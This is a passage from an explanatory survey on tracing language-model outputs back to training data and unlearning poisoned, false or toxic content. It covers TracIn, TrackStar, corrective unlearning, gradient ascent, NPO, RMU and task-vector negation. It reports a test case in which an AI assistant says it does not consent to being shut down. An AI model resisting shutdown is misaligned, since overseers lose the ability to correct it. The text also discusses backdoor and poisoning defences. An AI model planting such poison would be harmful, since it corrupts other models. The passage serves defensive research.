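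An influential document is not necessarily at fault, either. In one of their test cases, an AI assistant replied that it did not consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 passages merely shared short phrases with the reply. Influence was generally spread over many passages, so deleting the novel would probably change little, and few developers would want to delete it anyway. A passage also had a significant influence only when the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer, so a document that states a planted claim in the reverse order could be missed.

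### Following the training run with TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian by asking what each document did during training. Their method is called TracIn. When gradient descent trains on $z$ at step $t$ with step size $\eta_t$, it changes the parameters by $-\eta_t \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$. If the step is small, the loss on the bad answer $q$ falls by approximately

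$$\eta_t\, \nabla L(q, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_t).$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In a model with only two parameters, the false answer might have the gradient $(2, -1)$ and a planted article $(3, -2)$. Their dot product is 8, so with a step size of 0.01, training on the article reduces the loss on the false answer by about 0.08. Training on an article that corrects the falsehood, with the gradient $(-2, 1)$, would raise that loss by about 0.05. Garima and colleagues call documents with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

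A document's total influence is the sum over every step that used it, but computing that sum would mean replaying the whole training run. Developers normally save copies of the parameters, known as checkpoints, at intervals. TracIn's practical version uses only these:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z, \theta_{t_i}) \cdot \nabla L(q, \theta_{t_i}).$$

This approach does not assume that training has finished. Garima and colleagues also argue that it suits data with duplicates better than influence functions do. Influence functions estimate the effect of dropping one document, and dropping one of many copies may have no effect even when the copies together caused the fault. This advantage matters for poisoned data, which often consists of near-copies. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the checkpoint version also gives identical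 documents identical scores, whereas in the exact version a document's score depends on when the model was trained on it.

To test the method, Garima and colleagues mislabelled a tenth of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They then ranked each image by its influence on its own loss, which tends to be high for a mislabelled outlier. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, while ranking by influence functions caught less than half. But at least half the images in the method's top fifth had correct labels, and somebody would have had to look through them.

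TracIn is simple but needs a lot of computation. Computing a document's gradient takes about as much work as training on it, so scoring the whole training set at five checkpoints takes roughly five more passes through the data. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), people often use only the last checkpoint for this reason. The last checkpoint is a poor choice, because gradients are tiny once the loss has levelled off. In a test by Garima and colleagues on handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last one did. TracIn can also give inflated scores to a few outlying examples with very large gradients.

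### Searching a whole training set

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) showed that all the training text of a model with 8 billion parameters can be searched. The method, TrackStar, compresses each document's gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. It computes the compressed gradients once and reuses them for every query. The index for 365 million documents contains about 24 trillion numbers.

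BM25, an old search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query, was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a given fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that influence the model. The test of influence was to train the model for one more step on a passage and check how far the probability of the answer rose. Many influential passages did not contain the fact and only reinforced common names or typical relations between things. With larger models and training sets, influential passages were more likely to state the fact.

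For a planted falsehood, it seems sensible to start with a text search for the claim, then use attribution to find documents that support it without stating it. The poisoned examples behind a backdoor are easier to find if the trigger is known, since a search for the trigger phrase should return most of them.

The size of the search greatly affects how well an attribution method performs. Chang and colleagues also tested an earlier method, TRAK, with a score that equals 1 if a correct sentence always comes first. TRAK scored 0.401 when each search covered 300 distractors, and 0.001 when it covered 19.6 million sentences. They think details of TRAK that TrackStar changes caused much of the drop, but a method that does well on a few hundred candidates may still be useless on a real training set.

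In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) consider that influence functions take too much computation to run repeatedly during unlearning. They instead train a small classifier to predict which data owner's text an answer resembles. This works for fine-tuning data from a known list of contributors, but not for articles that an attacker plants across the web, because the attacker is not on the list.

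### Why a good detector still flags mostly clean documents

Suppose that 250 documents in a training set of 10 million are poisoned, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues. A detector has 90 per cent recall, meaning that it flags 90 per cent of the poison, and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, meaning that it flags one clean document in a thousand. It then flags

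$$0.9 \times 250 = 225 \ \text{poisoned and} \ 0.001 \times 9{,}999{,}750 \approx 10{,}000 \ \text{clean documents.}$$

Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, is $225 / 10{,}225$, or about 2 per cent, and it misses 25 poisoned documents. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 44,000.

Reviewing every flagged document for two minutes would take one person about 340 hours. A company could manage that, but the review would help only if the reader could recognise the poison. Without a review, the effect of wrongly flagged documents depends on the unlearning method. Retraining without the 10,000 clean documents would lose only a thousandth of the data. If the method instead pushes the model away from the forget set, 98 per cent of the text it pushes the model away from would be sound.

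Experiments on images support this. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) gave several unlearning methods imperfect lists of suspected poison. Retraining, and further fine-tuning on the remaining images, kept the models accurate. SCRUB, which trains a model away from its original answers on the forget set, removed the poison but greatly reduced accuracy, as did Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD). The researchers made the lists with their own detection method, and most were more precise than the one in the worked example, so a list with a precision of 2 per cent might do more damage. EK-FAC on its own produced lists with a precision of only 0.4 to 3.2 per cent, although poison was at least a hundred times more common in these datasets than in the example.

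### When part of the poison is still missing

The 25 missed documents are probably too few to restore the gibberish backdoor, since 100 were too few to create it. But if the attacker had planted 2,500, the same detector would miss 250. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues in which retraining failed with 80 per cent of the poison found, the attacker had put a small white patch on 500 images and labelled them all as one class. The 100 images that were not found were enough to teach the new model the fault again. The number of poisoned examples missed may therefore be a better guide to whether a fault will return than the percentage found.

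Goel and colleagues define corrective unlearning as removing the effect of all the manipulated data when the developer can identify only some of it. When a developer deletes a user's records on request, the main difficulty is the amount of computation, because the user specifies what to delete. Corrective unlearning adds a statistical problem, because the method has to infer something about the unidentified manipulated data from the identified part. Goel and colleagues suggest that this may be impossible when the identified part is small and the manipulation is hard to detect.

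They also assume that the known poison is a random sample of all the poison, as it would be if a developer carefully inspected a random portion of the training data. An automatic detector is less likely to provide such a sample, because it probably misses the unusual or well-disguised documents.

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, build on SSD, which changes parameters directly and so does not train on the contaminated remainder. SSD estimates how important each parameter $\theta_i$ is for the forget set, $I_F$, and for the training data as a whole, $I_D$. Where $I_F$ exceeds $I_D$ by more than a chosen factor, it shrinks the parameter:

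$$\theta_i \leftarrow \beta_i \theta_i, \qquad \beta_i = \min\left(\lambda\, \frac{I_D(i)}{I_F(i)},\ 1\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Undiscovered poison hardly affects $I_D$, because it is a tiny part of the average. Goel and colleagues found a plausible reason why this works on the white patch but not on swapped labels. For the patch, a few parameters were up to about 800 times as important to the forget set as to the retained data, whereas for swapped labels the effect was spread more evenly.

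SSD often damages a model by shrinking the wrong parameters. Potion estimates the parameters' importance in a way that produces fewer extreme ratios, and it searches for suitable settings. The search uses falling accuracy on the known poison's false labels as a sign that the undiscovered poison is losing its effect too, with a margin for going slightly too far. Schoepf and colleagues tested this with 0.2 to 2 per cent of the images poisoned and anything from one poisoned image to all of them identified. Potion restored the correct answer for 93.72 per cent of the poison, compared with 83.41 per cent for SSD and 40.68 per cent for retraining. The average loss of accuracy was 1.41 per cent with Potion and 5.68 per cent with SSD.

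Li and colleagues instead try to find more of the poisoned training images, starting from one wrong prediction. Their method, Delta-Influence, uses EK-FAC to score every training image's influence on that prediction. It then blurs, rotates or recolours the misclassified image, pairs it with a random label and scores the training images again. The scores of poisoned images drop consistently because the change breaks their link to the error, while those of clean images show no clear pattern. The method flags an image if its score drops sharply under enough of these changes.

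Retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack's success rate to below 5 per cent in all six combinations of three attacks and two datasets, while using EK-FAC alone achieved this in three. Precision was still only 2.1 to 37.3 per cent. In one case, the method found all 125 poisoned images but must have flagged about 4,300 in total.

The share of the poisoned images that Delta-Influence had to find depended on the attack. It had to find nearly all of them when the poison was a faint pattern spread over the whole image. In an attack called Witches' Brew, which leaves the labels correct, it found 19.4 per cent of the poisoned images in CIFAR-10. Removing those ended the attack, while removing the other 80.6 per cent had no effect.

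The search failed on CIFAR-10 when it started from a known poisoned training image, so it should start from the bad output. On a larger set of photographs, starting from five bad outputs rather than one raised precision from 49.0 to 66.7 per cent. Several user reports of the same falsehood may therefore help a developer much more than one.

Both methods were tested mainly on image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Goel and colleagues found that SCRUB worked well on medical scans with only two possible labels, since a model pushed away from the wrong label can only choose the right one. Repair is harder in language models, because a model pushed away from one false dosage can still give countless others.

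### Matching the format of the retain set

The retain set shows which behaviour unlearning should leave alone, and a badly chosen one can make the result misleading. Yao and colleagues found that its format matters. If the forget set contains questions and answers and the retain set contains pages from books, a model can satisfy both by producing nonsense after every question and normal prose after every page. It has then learned to react to the format and may still produce the unwanted content in another format. They therefore paired harmful questions and answers with ordinary ones from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, and passages from a Harry Potter novel with passages from other books. They report the effect of format as an observation, without an experiment that varies format alone, so its size is unknown.

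The model can still learn other shortcuts when the forget and retain sets share a format. To reduce invented answers, Yao and colleagues put deliberately misleading questions in the forget set and straightforward ones in the retain set. They acknowledge that the model only needs to learn to tell the two apart. A user who asks a straightforward question may therefore get the same false answer as before. A stricter retain set would also match the forget set in subject and tone, and differ only in whether the answer is acceptable.

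### What belongs in a hate-speech forget set

For hate speech, such close matches are easy to think of, because harmless texts often contain the same words.

Quoted slurs are the most common case. An employee may ask a model to turn a colleague's racist remark into a formal complaint, and a historian may want a summary of a fascist speech. If the forget set includes every text that contains a slur, unlearning may ruin these answers too. Yao and colleagues compute the loss only on the answer, which they found much more effective than including the prompt, so their method does not train directly against slurs in the user's prompt. The developer still has to decide whether the model may repeat them in its answer. A complaint that only paraphrases the remark is safer to display but weaker evidence.

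Friendly uses of reclaimed terms should be in the retain set, preferably chosen by people who use the terms that way. "Queer", for example, was long an insult, and many gay people now use it for themselves. Whether it offends depends on who is speaking to whom, which is often unclear from the prompt. Leaving friendly uses out of the forget set may not be enough to protect them, since unlearning the hostile uses changes the probability of the same tokens.

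Counter-speech answers a hateful message, often by repeating its claim to refute it. A developer who selects forget examples by toxicity score (a classifier's estimate of how likely readers are to find a text abusive or hateful) will probably include some of these replies by mistake. They make excellent retain examples, with the hateful message as the prompt and the rebuttal as the answer. Their subject and much of their vocabulary match the forget set, so the model cannot rely on either to tell rebuttals from forget examples. But somebody has to write or collect the rebuttals, which loses part of the saving that attracted Yao and colleagues to unlearning.

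Moderation examples are a convenient source of forget data because the posts are already labelled. However, a platform may also want the same model to judge whether new posts break its rules, and unlearning the posts could weaken that judgment. One solution is to use each post in the forget set as the answer to a request for abuse, and in the retain set as part of a prompt whose answer is a verdict with reasons. This limits what unlearning can achieve, because a model that can recognise a slur and explain why it hurts still has most of the knowledge it needs to write one. A developer who wants to keep the model's moderation ability is therefore trying to suppress abusive outputs rather than remove the knowledge behind them.

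## The main unlearning methods, step by step

Once a developer has a forget set and a retain set, an unlearning method uses them to change the model. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation lower the probability of the bad answers. Representation misdirection disrupts the model's hidden activations, and task-vector negation subtracts a change in the parameters. All four date from 2024 or earlier, and many newer methods modify one of them.

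### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent runs the ordinary training step in reverse. For a prompt $x$ and a bad answer $y$, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \lambda\, \nabla \ell(x, y; \theta_t),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the answer and $\lambda$ the step size. The developer takes a few examples from the forget set, computes the gradient, adds it to the parameters and repeats. This requires no examples of good answers, and each step takes about as much computation as a step of fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues chose ascent because it lowers the probability of harmful tokens directly, whereas reinforcement learning has to make better answers likelier until they overtake the harmful ones. Their runs used about 1,000 batches of one or two examples and took some 2 per cent of the time of a full run of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

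Ascent has no natural end, because the loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of its probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed for a simple classifier that the gradient stays roughly the same size even when the model has practically stopped predicting the unwanted label. Ascent therefore keeps changing the parameters about as much as before after the answer has gone, which can damage the rest of the model's behaviour because it depends on the same parameters.

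Yao and colleagues applied plain gradient ascent to OPT-1.3B. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful answers had risen above 60, yet the model still answered a request for insults with an insult. After about 1,000 batches, it produced only blank space or nonsense. Nothing in this run preserved the model's ability to answer normal prompts, so it lost that too. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated the word "Answer".

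The loss was misleading, probably because it only measures how likely the recorded answers are. A model can become extremely unlikely to give those answers and still write other insults. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend continuing for three to five times as many batches after the loss has shot up. This rule of thumb comes from small models, and the extra training makes it more important to preserve the model's answers to normal prompts.

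### The three-part objective

Their full method adds two further terms to ascent. Each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \epsilon_1 \nabla L_{\mathrm{fgt}} - \epsilon_2 \nabla L_{\mathrm{rdn}} - \epsilon_3 \nabla L_{\mathrm{nor}},$$

where the three weights $\epsilon$ set how strongly each term counts. The forget term, $L_{\mathrm{fgt}}$, is the loss on the bad answers with its sign reversed, so reducing it amounts to gradient ascent.

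The random-mismatch term, $L_{\mathrm{rdn}}$, pairs each harmful prompt with answers to unrelated normal questions and trains the model to give those instead. One reason for it is that ascent can be slow to start. If the model is nearly certain of a bad answer, the gradient $g$ of the loss on that answer is tiny. With a gradient $h$ for the random answer, a step of size $\lambda$ raises the loss on the bad answer by roughly

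$$\lambda \lVert g \rVert^2 - \lambda\, g \cdot h.$$

If $g$ has length 0.01, the first part is $0.0001\lambda$. The second part can add as much as $0.01\lambda$ if $h$ has length 1 and points exactly opposite to $g$. But the gradient of a random answer may just as well point the same way as $g$ and slow the forgetting, so this benefit is unreliable. A more dependable benefit is that the random answers are grammatical, so the model keeps training on well-formed sentences while it forgets.

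The third term, $L_{\mathrm{nor}}$, protects normal behaviour. For every token of every normal answer, it compares the probabilities $p_{\theta^o}$ from the original model with the current ones:

$$L_{\mathrm{nor}} = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^o}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, p_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big).$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With the original model's distribution first, the penalty is large when the new model gives very little probability to a token that the original considered likely. Yao and colleagues found that this penalty preserved normal answers better than simply training on them. It probably helps that the original model's probabilities cover every possible next token, while a recorded answer gives only one token at each position.

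The method depends heavily on its settings. In the harmfulness experiments, the weight on gradient ascent ranged from 0.05 to 2, depending on the model and on whether the random answers were included. The method also doesn't specify how the model should respond to a harmful prompt. A developer who doesn't want blank outputs can replace the random answers with a fixed refusal, but this teaches the model to decline and doesn't guarantee that it can no longer produce the abusive answer.

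### Why ascent can move away from the retrained model

Ascent makes a model worse on the forget set, but retraining often does not. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, trace many of its failures to statistical dependence between the forget set and the retained data. The clearest case is a forget set $F$ drawn at random from the training data. A model retrained without $F$ has never seen these examples, so it should do as well on them as on any new ones. For its accuracy on the forget set and on the test set, they prove that

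$$\Pr\big(|\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{test}} - \mathrm{Acc}_F| \geq \epsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}.$$

With 1,000 forgotten examples, the chance that a retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its test accuracy by five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3 per cent. If gradient ascent has pushed accuracy on the forget set far below test accuracy, it has almost certainly lowered it more than retraining would have.

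Adding ordinary training on the retain set doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose a model has a single weight and every training example supports the same rule. Retraining without some of the examples leaves the weight unchanged, since the remaining ones support the rule just as well. But if the objective subtracts the average loss on the forget set from the average loss on the retain set, the two cancel. Only the usual penalty on large weights remains, and it drives the weight to zero, so the model loses a rule that all the retained data supports. In more general versions of this problem, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found ranges of conditions in which the combined method moves away from the retrained solution from the first step, so stopping early cannot help.

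The damage can also be permanent. In one of their examples, a small classifier is trained on 14 points, four of them identical, and must then forget two of those four. The push away from the two forgotten copies cancels the pull of the two retained ones, so the method behaves as if none of the four existed. The resulting boundary classifies 10 of the 12 retained points correctly, while retraining gets 11 right. Further training on the retained points does not fix this, because the classifier is stuck in a local minimum, where every small change increases the loss.

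They also tested ascent on image classifiers, comparing the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either barely changed the models or broke them. Some runs seemed to succeed when the forget set contained only ten random images, but choosing the right step size and stopping point would have required knowing the final score in advance. On another forget set, the runs that worked used about a quarter as much computation as retraining to forget 0.2 per cent of the data.

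None of these experiments used language models. The proofs also do not quite cover the method of Yao and colleagues, which keeps the model's outputs close to the original ones instead of training it on retained answers. The proofs matter most when the aim is to match a retrained model. But dependence between the forget and retain sets is also a problem for a developer who only wants the model to stop producing abuse, because both sets may contain the same slurs.

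### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps the aim of gradient ascent but weakens the push on an answer as that answer becomes less likely. Zhang and Lin's team derived it from direct preference optimisation (DPO). An unlearning request supplies only the rejected answer of each pair, so they dropped the preferred one from the formula. Let

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

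be the probability that the current model gives to the bad answer, divided by its probability in the original model. For one example, the NPO loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta > 0$ sets how soon the push weakens.

The effect appears when one differentiates the loss. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{\beta\, r^{\beta - 1}\, \nabla r}{1 + r^{\beta}}.$$

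Since $\nabla r = r\, \nabla \log r$, and the original model's probability is a constant, this becomes

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2 r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The last factor is the gradient that ascent uses. NPO therefore takes the same steps as ascent, multiplied by a weight that depends on how far the answer's probability has fallen. At the start, $r = 1$ and the weight is 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight drops to 0.24 when $\log r = -20$ and to 0.005 when $\log r = -60$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 for every $r$, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

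The weight also differs between examples. If the model has already unlearned one insult but not another, nearly all the remaining update targets the second, whereas gradient ascent would keep targeting both. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's stability to its loss having a lower bound. The shrinking gradient matters as well, because the bound alone would not be enough if the model could approach it in large steps.

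For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. This is because NPO's steps shrink exponentially as the distance grows. If a model at distance $s$ moves by $e^{-s}$ per unit of time, then $s = \log(1 + t)$. It reaches a distance of 5 after 147 units of time and a distance of 10 after about 22,000. The model still drifts, but a developer has far more time to stop. The proof assumes that the forgotten examples are nearly unrelated to one another, which would not be true of a collection of similar insults.

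They also tested NPO on Llama-2-7B-chat with TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, a model retrained without them gives a clean comparison. Forgetting counts as successful if a statistical test comparing the unlearned model's answers with the retrained model's gives a p-value above 0.05. When forgetting 1 per cent of the authors, gradient ascent did best at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. At 5 per cent, only versions of NPO passed. At 10 per cent, only NPO combined with training on the retain set passed while keeping most of the model's utility, and with a heavier weight on the retain set it could forget 50 or even 90 per cent.

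Passing the statistical test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with at most 300 questions the test may miss a real difference. But the comparison with gradient ascent is fair, since the test was the same for every method.

Training on the retain set also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this training preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts. The unlearned model then writes fluent sentences with the wrong details, much as a retrained model would if asked about an author absent from its training data. That is a good result for a deletion request, but a developer who wants fewer false statements gets one false statement in place of another.

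NPO can also stop early. The ratio $r$ is computed over the whole answer, so in a 40-token answer, $\log r = -60$ means that each token has become on average about 4.5 times less likely. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the weight has by then fallen to 0.005, and NPO barely lowers the answer's probability any further. The recorded wording is now extremely improbable, but a paraphrase may not be, so this looks much more like suppression than removal.

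### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) does not train on the model's answers at all. It changes the hidden activations that the model produces when it reads text on an unwanted subject. As Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, describe it, the method begins by choosing a layer and a random direction $u$ of length 1, which then stays fixed. The forget term is

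$$L_F = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F} \sum_{t \in x} \big\lVert M(t) - c\,u \big\rVert^2,$$

where $M(t)$ is the activation at the chosen layer for token $t$ and $c$ sets the length of the target. The retain term compares the activations on harmless text with those of a frozen copy of the original model:

$$L_R = \mathbb{E}_{x \in R} \sum_{t \in x} \big\lVert M(t) - M_{\mathrm{frozen}}(t) \big\rVert^2.$$

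Training minimises $L_F + \alpha L_R$, where $\alpha$ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping.

A random target does not represent ignorance, politeness or anything else. It probably works because every token in the forget set gets the same target. The later layers receive only the chosen layer's output, and if that is always close to $c\,u$, it no longer distinguishes one forbidden question from another. A random direction is also unlikely to resemble anything the later layers use. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any given direction is typically about 0.016, where 1 would mean that the two are identical.

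RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. An early version of the method shifted the model's activations in a meaningful direction, from expertise towards ignorance. It took the activations for a prompt stating that the model was a novice at, say, penetration testing, subtracted those for a prompt stating that it was an expert, and added the difference to the original activation. This kept the rest of the activation's content, whereas the random target overwrites it.

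The early version lowered the biosecurity score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. An implementation of Yao and colleagues' approach left the biosecurity score at 59.5 and cut the MMLU score to 45.2. To save memory, the researchers updated only the chosen layer and the two before it, which let them apply the method to a model with 34 billion parameters.

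This efficiency has a drawback if the aim is removal, because the earlier layers do not change. Whatever they compute about the subject is still there, and the method only keeps it from reaching the later layers. Atil and colleagues note that further training on related material can often recover knowledge that methods of this kind were meant to remove.

RMU needs plain text on the unwanted subject, such as research papers, rather than pairs of questions and bad answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports better results when the retain set is general Wikipedia text than when it is harmless text from the same field, which tended to teach the model the unwanted knowledge again. Yao and colleagues give almost the opposite advice, to match the format of the two sets. For hate speech, examples in the retain set that quote slurs would pull the activations back towards their old values, but without them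 RMU may scramble every text in which a slur occurs, including a complaint about it.

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes the related criticism that RMU disturbs all features of an activation alike, although harmful and harmless knowledge partly share the same ones. It proposes disturbing only selected features. *Don't Forget It!* (2025) points out that nobody can tell from the changed parameters what the model has lost. It also considers RMU computationally demanding because it computes gradients on both the forget and the retain data. By that standard, though, most of the methods here are demanding, and RMU needs less compute than those that update every layer.

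The length of the target also matters. If $c$ is small compared with the activations, the target may not disturb them enough. A variant called Adaptive RMU sets $c$ according to the length of the activations it replaces. Neither version reduces abuse much, however. Atil and colleagues reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 per cent with an objective like RMU's, probably because the model represents toxicity differently from one layer to the next.

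### Task-vector negation

Task-vector negation starts by making the model worse. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a copy of the model on toxic text and record how each parameter has changed. This list of changes is the task vector:

$$\tau = \theta_{\mathrm{toxic}} - \theta_{\mathrm{original}}.$$

They then return to the original model and apply the changes in reverse,

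$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta_{\mathrm{original}} - \lambda \tau,$$

with a strength $\lambda$ that they choose by testing several values on held-out examples. If toxic training raised one parameter from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in the vector is 0.03, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the new model has 0.485 in that place.

After one fine-tuning run, the method requires only subtraction. A developer can try a different strength in minutes without retraining, and can reuse the vector on another model with the same architecture. Training does not require a retain set, but the developer needs some normal text to check how each strength affects the model's utility. The method also carries a modest security risk, because somebody has to create a deliberately abusive model and keep it out of circulation.

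Ilharco and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Large, using online comments with a high toxicity score. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent brought the share to zero, but only because the model stopped producing language, with perplexity above ten billion. Fine-tuning on polite comments reduced the share to 1.8 per cent. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect, which is good evidence that the improvement depends on the direction of the change, not just on disturbing the model.

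The method assumes that if moving the parameters in one direction makes a model more abusive, moving them in the opposite direction makes it less so. This often holds for small changes, but it isn't guaranteed for large ones. A second problem is that fine-tuning on abusive comments also teaches the model to write short, informal English about the news, and subtraction reverses that as well.

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that plain negation does not work well on Llama-2-7B because the toxic vector overlaps with vectors for unrelated tasks. Subtracting enough of it to reduce toxicity also harmed reasoning and general knowledge. The paper's method compares the toxic vector with those of seven other fine-tuned models, trained on data such as physics books, Roman novels and instructions. It removes the part the toxic vector shares with them and subtracts only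 the rest. This reduced toxicity while preserving accuracy on the control tasks.

### Selective knowledge negation

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, had earlier tried to improve the bad model instead of cleaning up the vector. Their method, selective knowledge negation unlearning (SKU), trains that model in three ways at once:

1. It learns the harmful answers to harmful prompts, as in plain negation.
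2. It learns harmful answers that belong to other prompts, so that it picks up harmful content more broadly.
3. It learns to answer normal prompts differently from the original model.

The method then subtracts the whole change from the original parameters. Most of the improvement over plain negation comes from the second part, training on mismatched pairs. GPT-4 judged 3 per cent of Llama-2-7B's answers to prompts in the forget set harmful when this part was included and 28.5 per cent when it was left out, compared with 35 per cent under plain negation. The mismatched pairs presumably make the change depend less on particular questions and more on what the harmful answers share.

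The third part helped in the experiments, though the reason is harder to explain. Without it, the perplexity of Llama-2-7B's answers to normal prompts rose from 24.86 to 30.45. Liu and colleagues reason that if the bad model diverges from the original on normal prompts, subtraction will reverse the divergence and so preserve normal behaviour. But the original model has zero KL divergence from itself, and a small step away from it in either direction increases the divergence by about the same amount. By that argument the third part should do harm, so it may work for some other reason.

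SKU also changes normal answers more than its perplexity suggests, leaving them fluent but often different from the original model's. On a scale of similarity to the original model's answers, the original scored 0.85 and the model after SKU scored −1.21. Plain negation did slightly worse, at −1.34, and gradient ascent much worse, at −2.12. Liu and colleagues tested only direct requests and leave open whether SKU withstands prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

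### What researchers use now

Researchers now mostly use NPO and RMU as starting points and baselines for new methods. They still use plain gradient ascent, mainly as a baseline, because it is simple and its failures are well known. Newer methods tend to be more selective, as with feature-selective RMU and decomposed task vectors, or to need less manual tuning.

Tuning remains a serious difficulty. Atil and colleagues let the training process adjust $\alpha$, the weight on the retain term, and in their toxicity experiments it ended at 78 for Mistral-7B and 0.41 for Olmo3-7B. A value copied from one model to another could therefore be wrong by a factor of almost 200. To unlearn dangerous knowledge, they replaced RMU's distances with a measure of angle and reported the best balance of forgetting and utility on three of four models. Their method scored zero on the fourth, Llama3.1-8B, as Adaptive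 RMU did on Mistral-7B. Such a score almost certainly means that general knowledge had fallen to about the level of guessing.

The language-model experiments described here used open models with at most 34 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems. The table below compares the methods within that range. All of them ultimately change the model's parameters, but the third column lists what each objective acts on directly.

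| Method | Data needed | Acts on | Cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Bad answers | Output probabilities | A short fine-tuning run | Nonsense on all prompts if it runs too long |
| Three-part objective of Yao and colleagues | Bad answers, unrelated answers, normal questions and answers | Output probabilities | A short fine-tuning run, plus the original model's outputs on normal text | Blanks or nonsense on harmful prompts; sensitive to its weights |
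| NPO | Bad answers, and in practice a retain set | Output probabilities | Fine-tuning, plus the original model's probabilities for the bad answers | Fluent answers with wrong details; paraphrases may survive |
| RMU | Text on the unwanted subject, general text | Activations at one layer | Fine-tuning of three layers | Confused answers on related harmless subjects; little effect on toxicity |
| Task-vector negation | Examples of the bad behaviour, held-out text for choosing the strength | Weights | One fine-tuning run and a subtraction | Much of the behaviour remains, or other abilities suffer |
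| SKU | Harmful and normal questions and answers | Weights | One fine-tuning run with three objectives and a subtraction | Normal answers drift away from the original ones |

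## Results on toxicity and hate speech

Researchers have tried all of these methods on abusive or otherwise harmful answers, and many report large improvements. In the best-known case, the share of harmful answers fell from 47 per cent to 1 per cent. How meaningful such a figure is depends on how the researchers obtained it and on what the model wrote instead of the harmful answers.

### How researchers measure toxicity

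A toxicity test needs prompts likely to elicit abuse and a judge to score the model's responses. The usual prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. Recent unlearning studies use its challenge set, 1,199 openings meant to provoke toxic continuations, so their scores probably reflect much more toxicity than an ordinary user would see.

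Studies usually measure toxicity with Perspective API, an online service that gives each text a score between 0 and 1. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) reports the average score over a model's continuations. An average of 0.2 can mean that every continuation is slightly rude, or that a fifth of them are vicious and the rest harmless. Other studies report the percentage of texts that a classifier flags, so their figures are on a different scale.

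Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, without direct support for moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the service as part of the field's measurement infrastructure. After the closure, researchers will be able to compare a new model with published results only if the old outputs still exist and somebody scores them again with another classifier.

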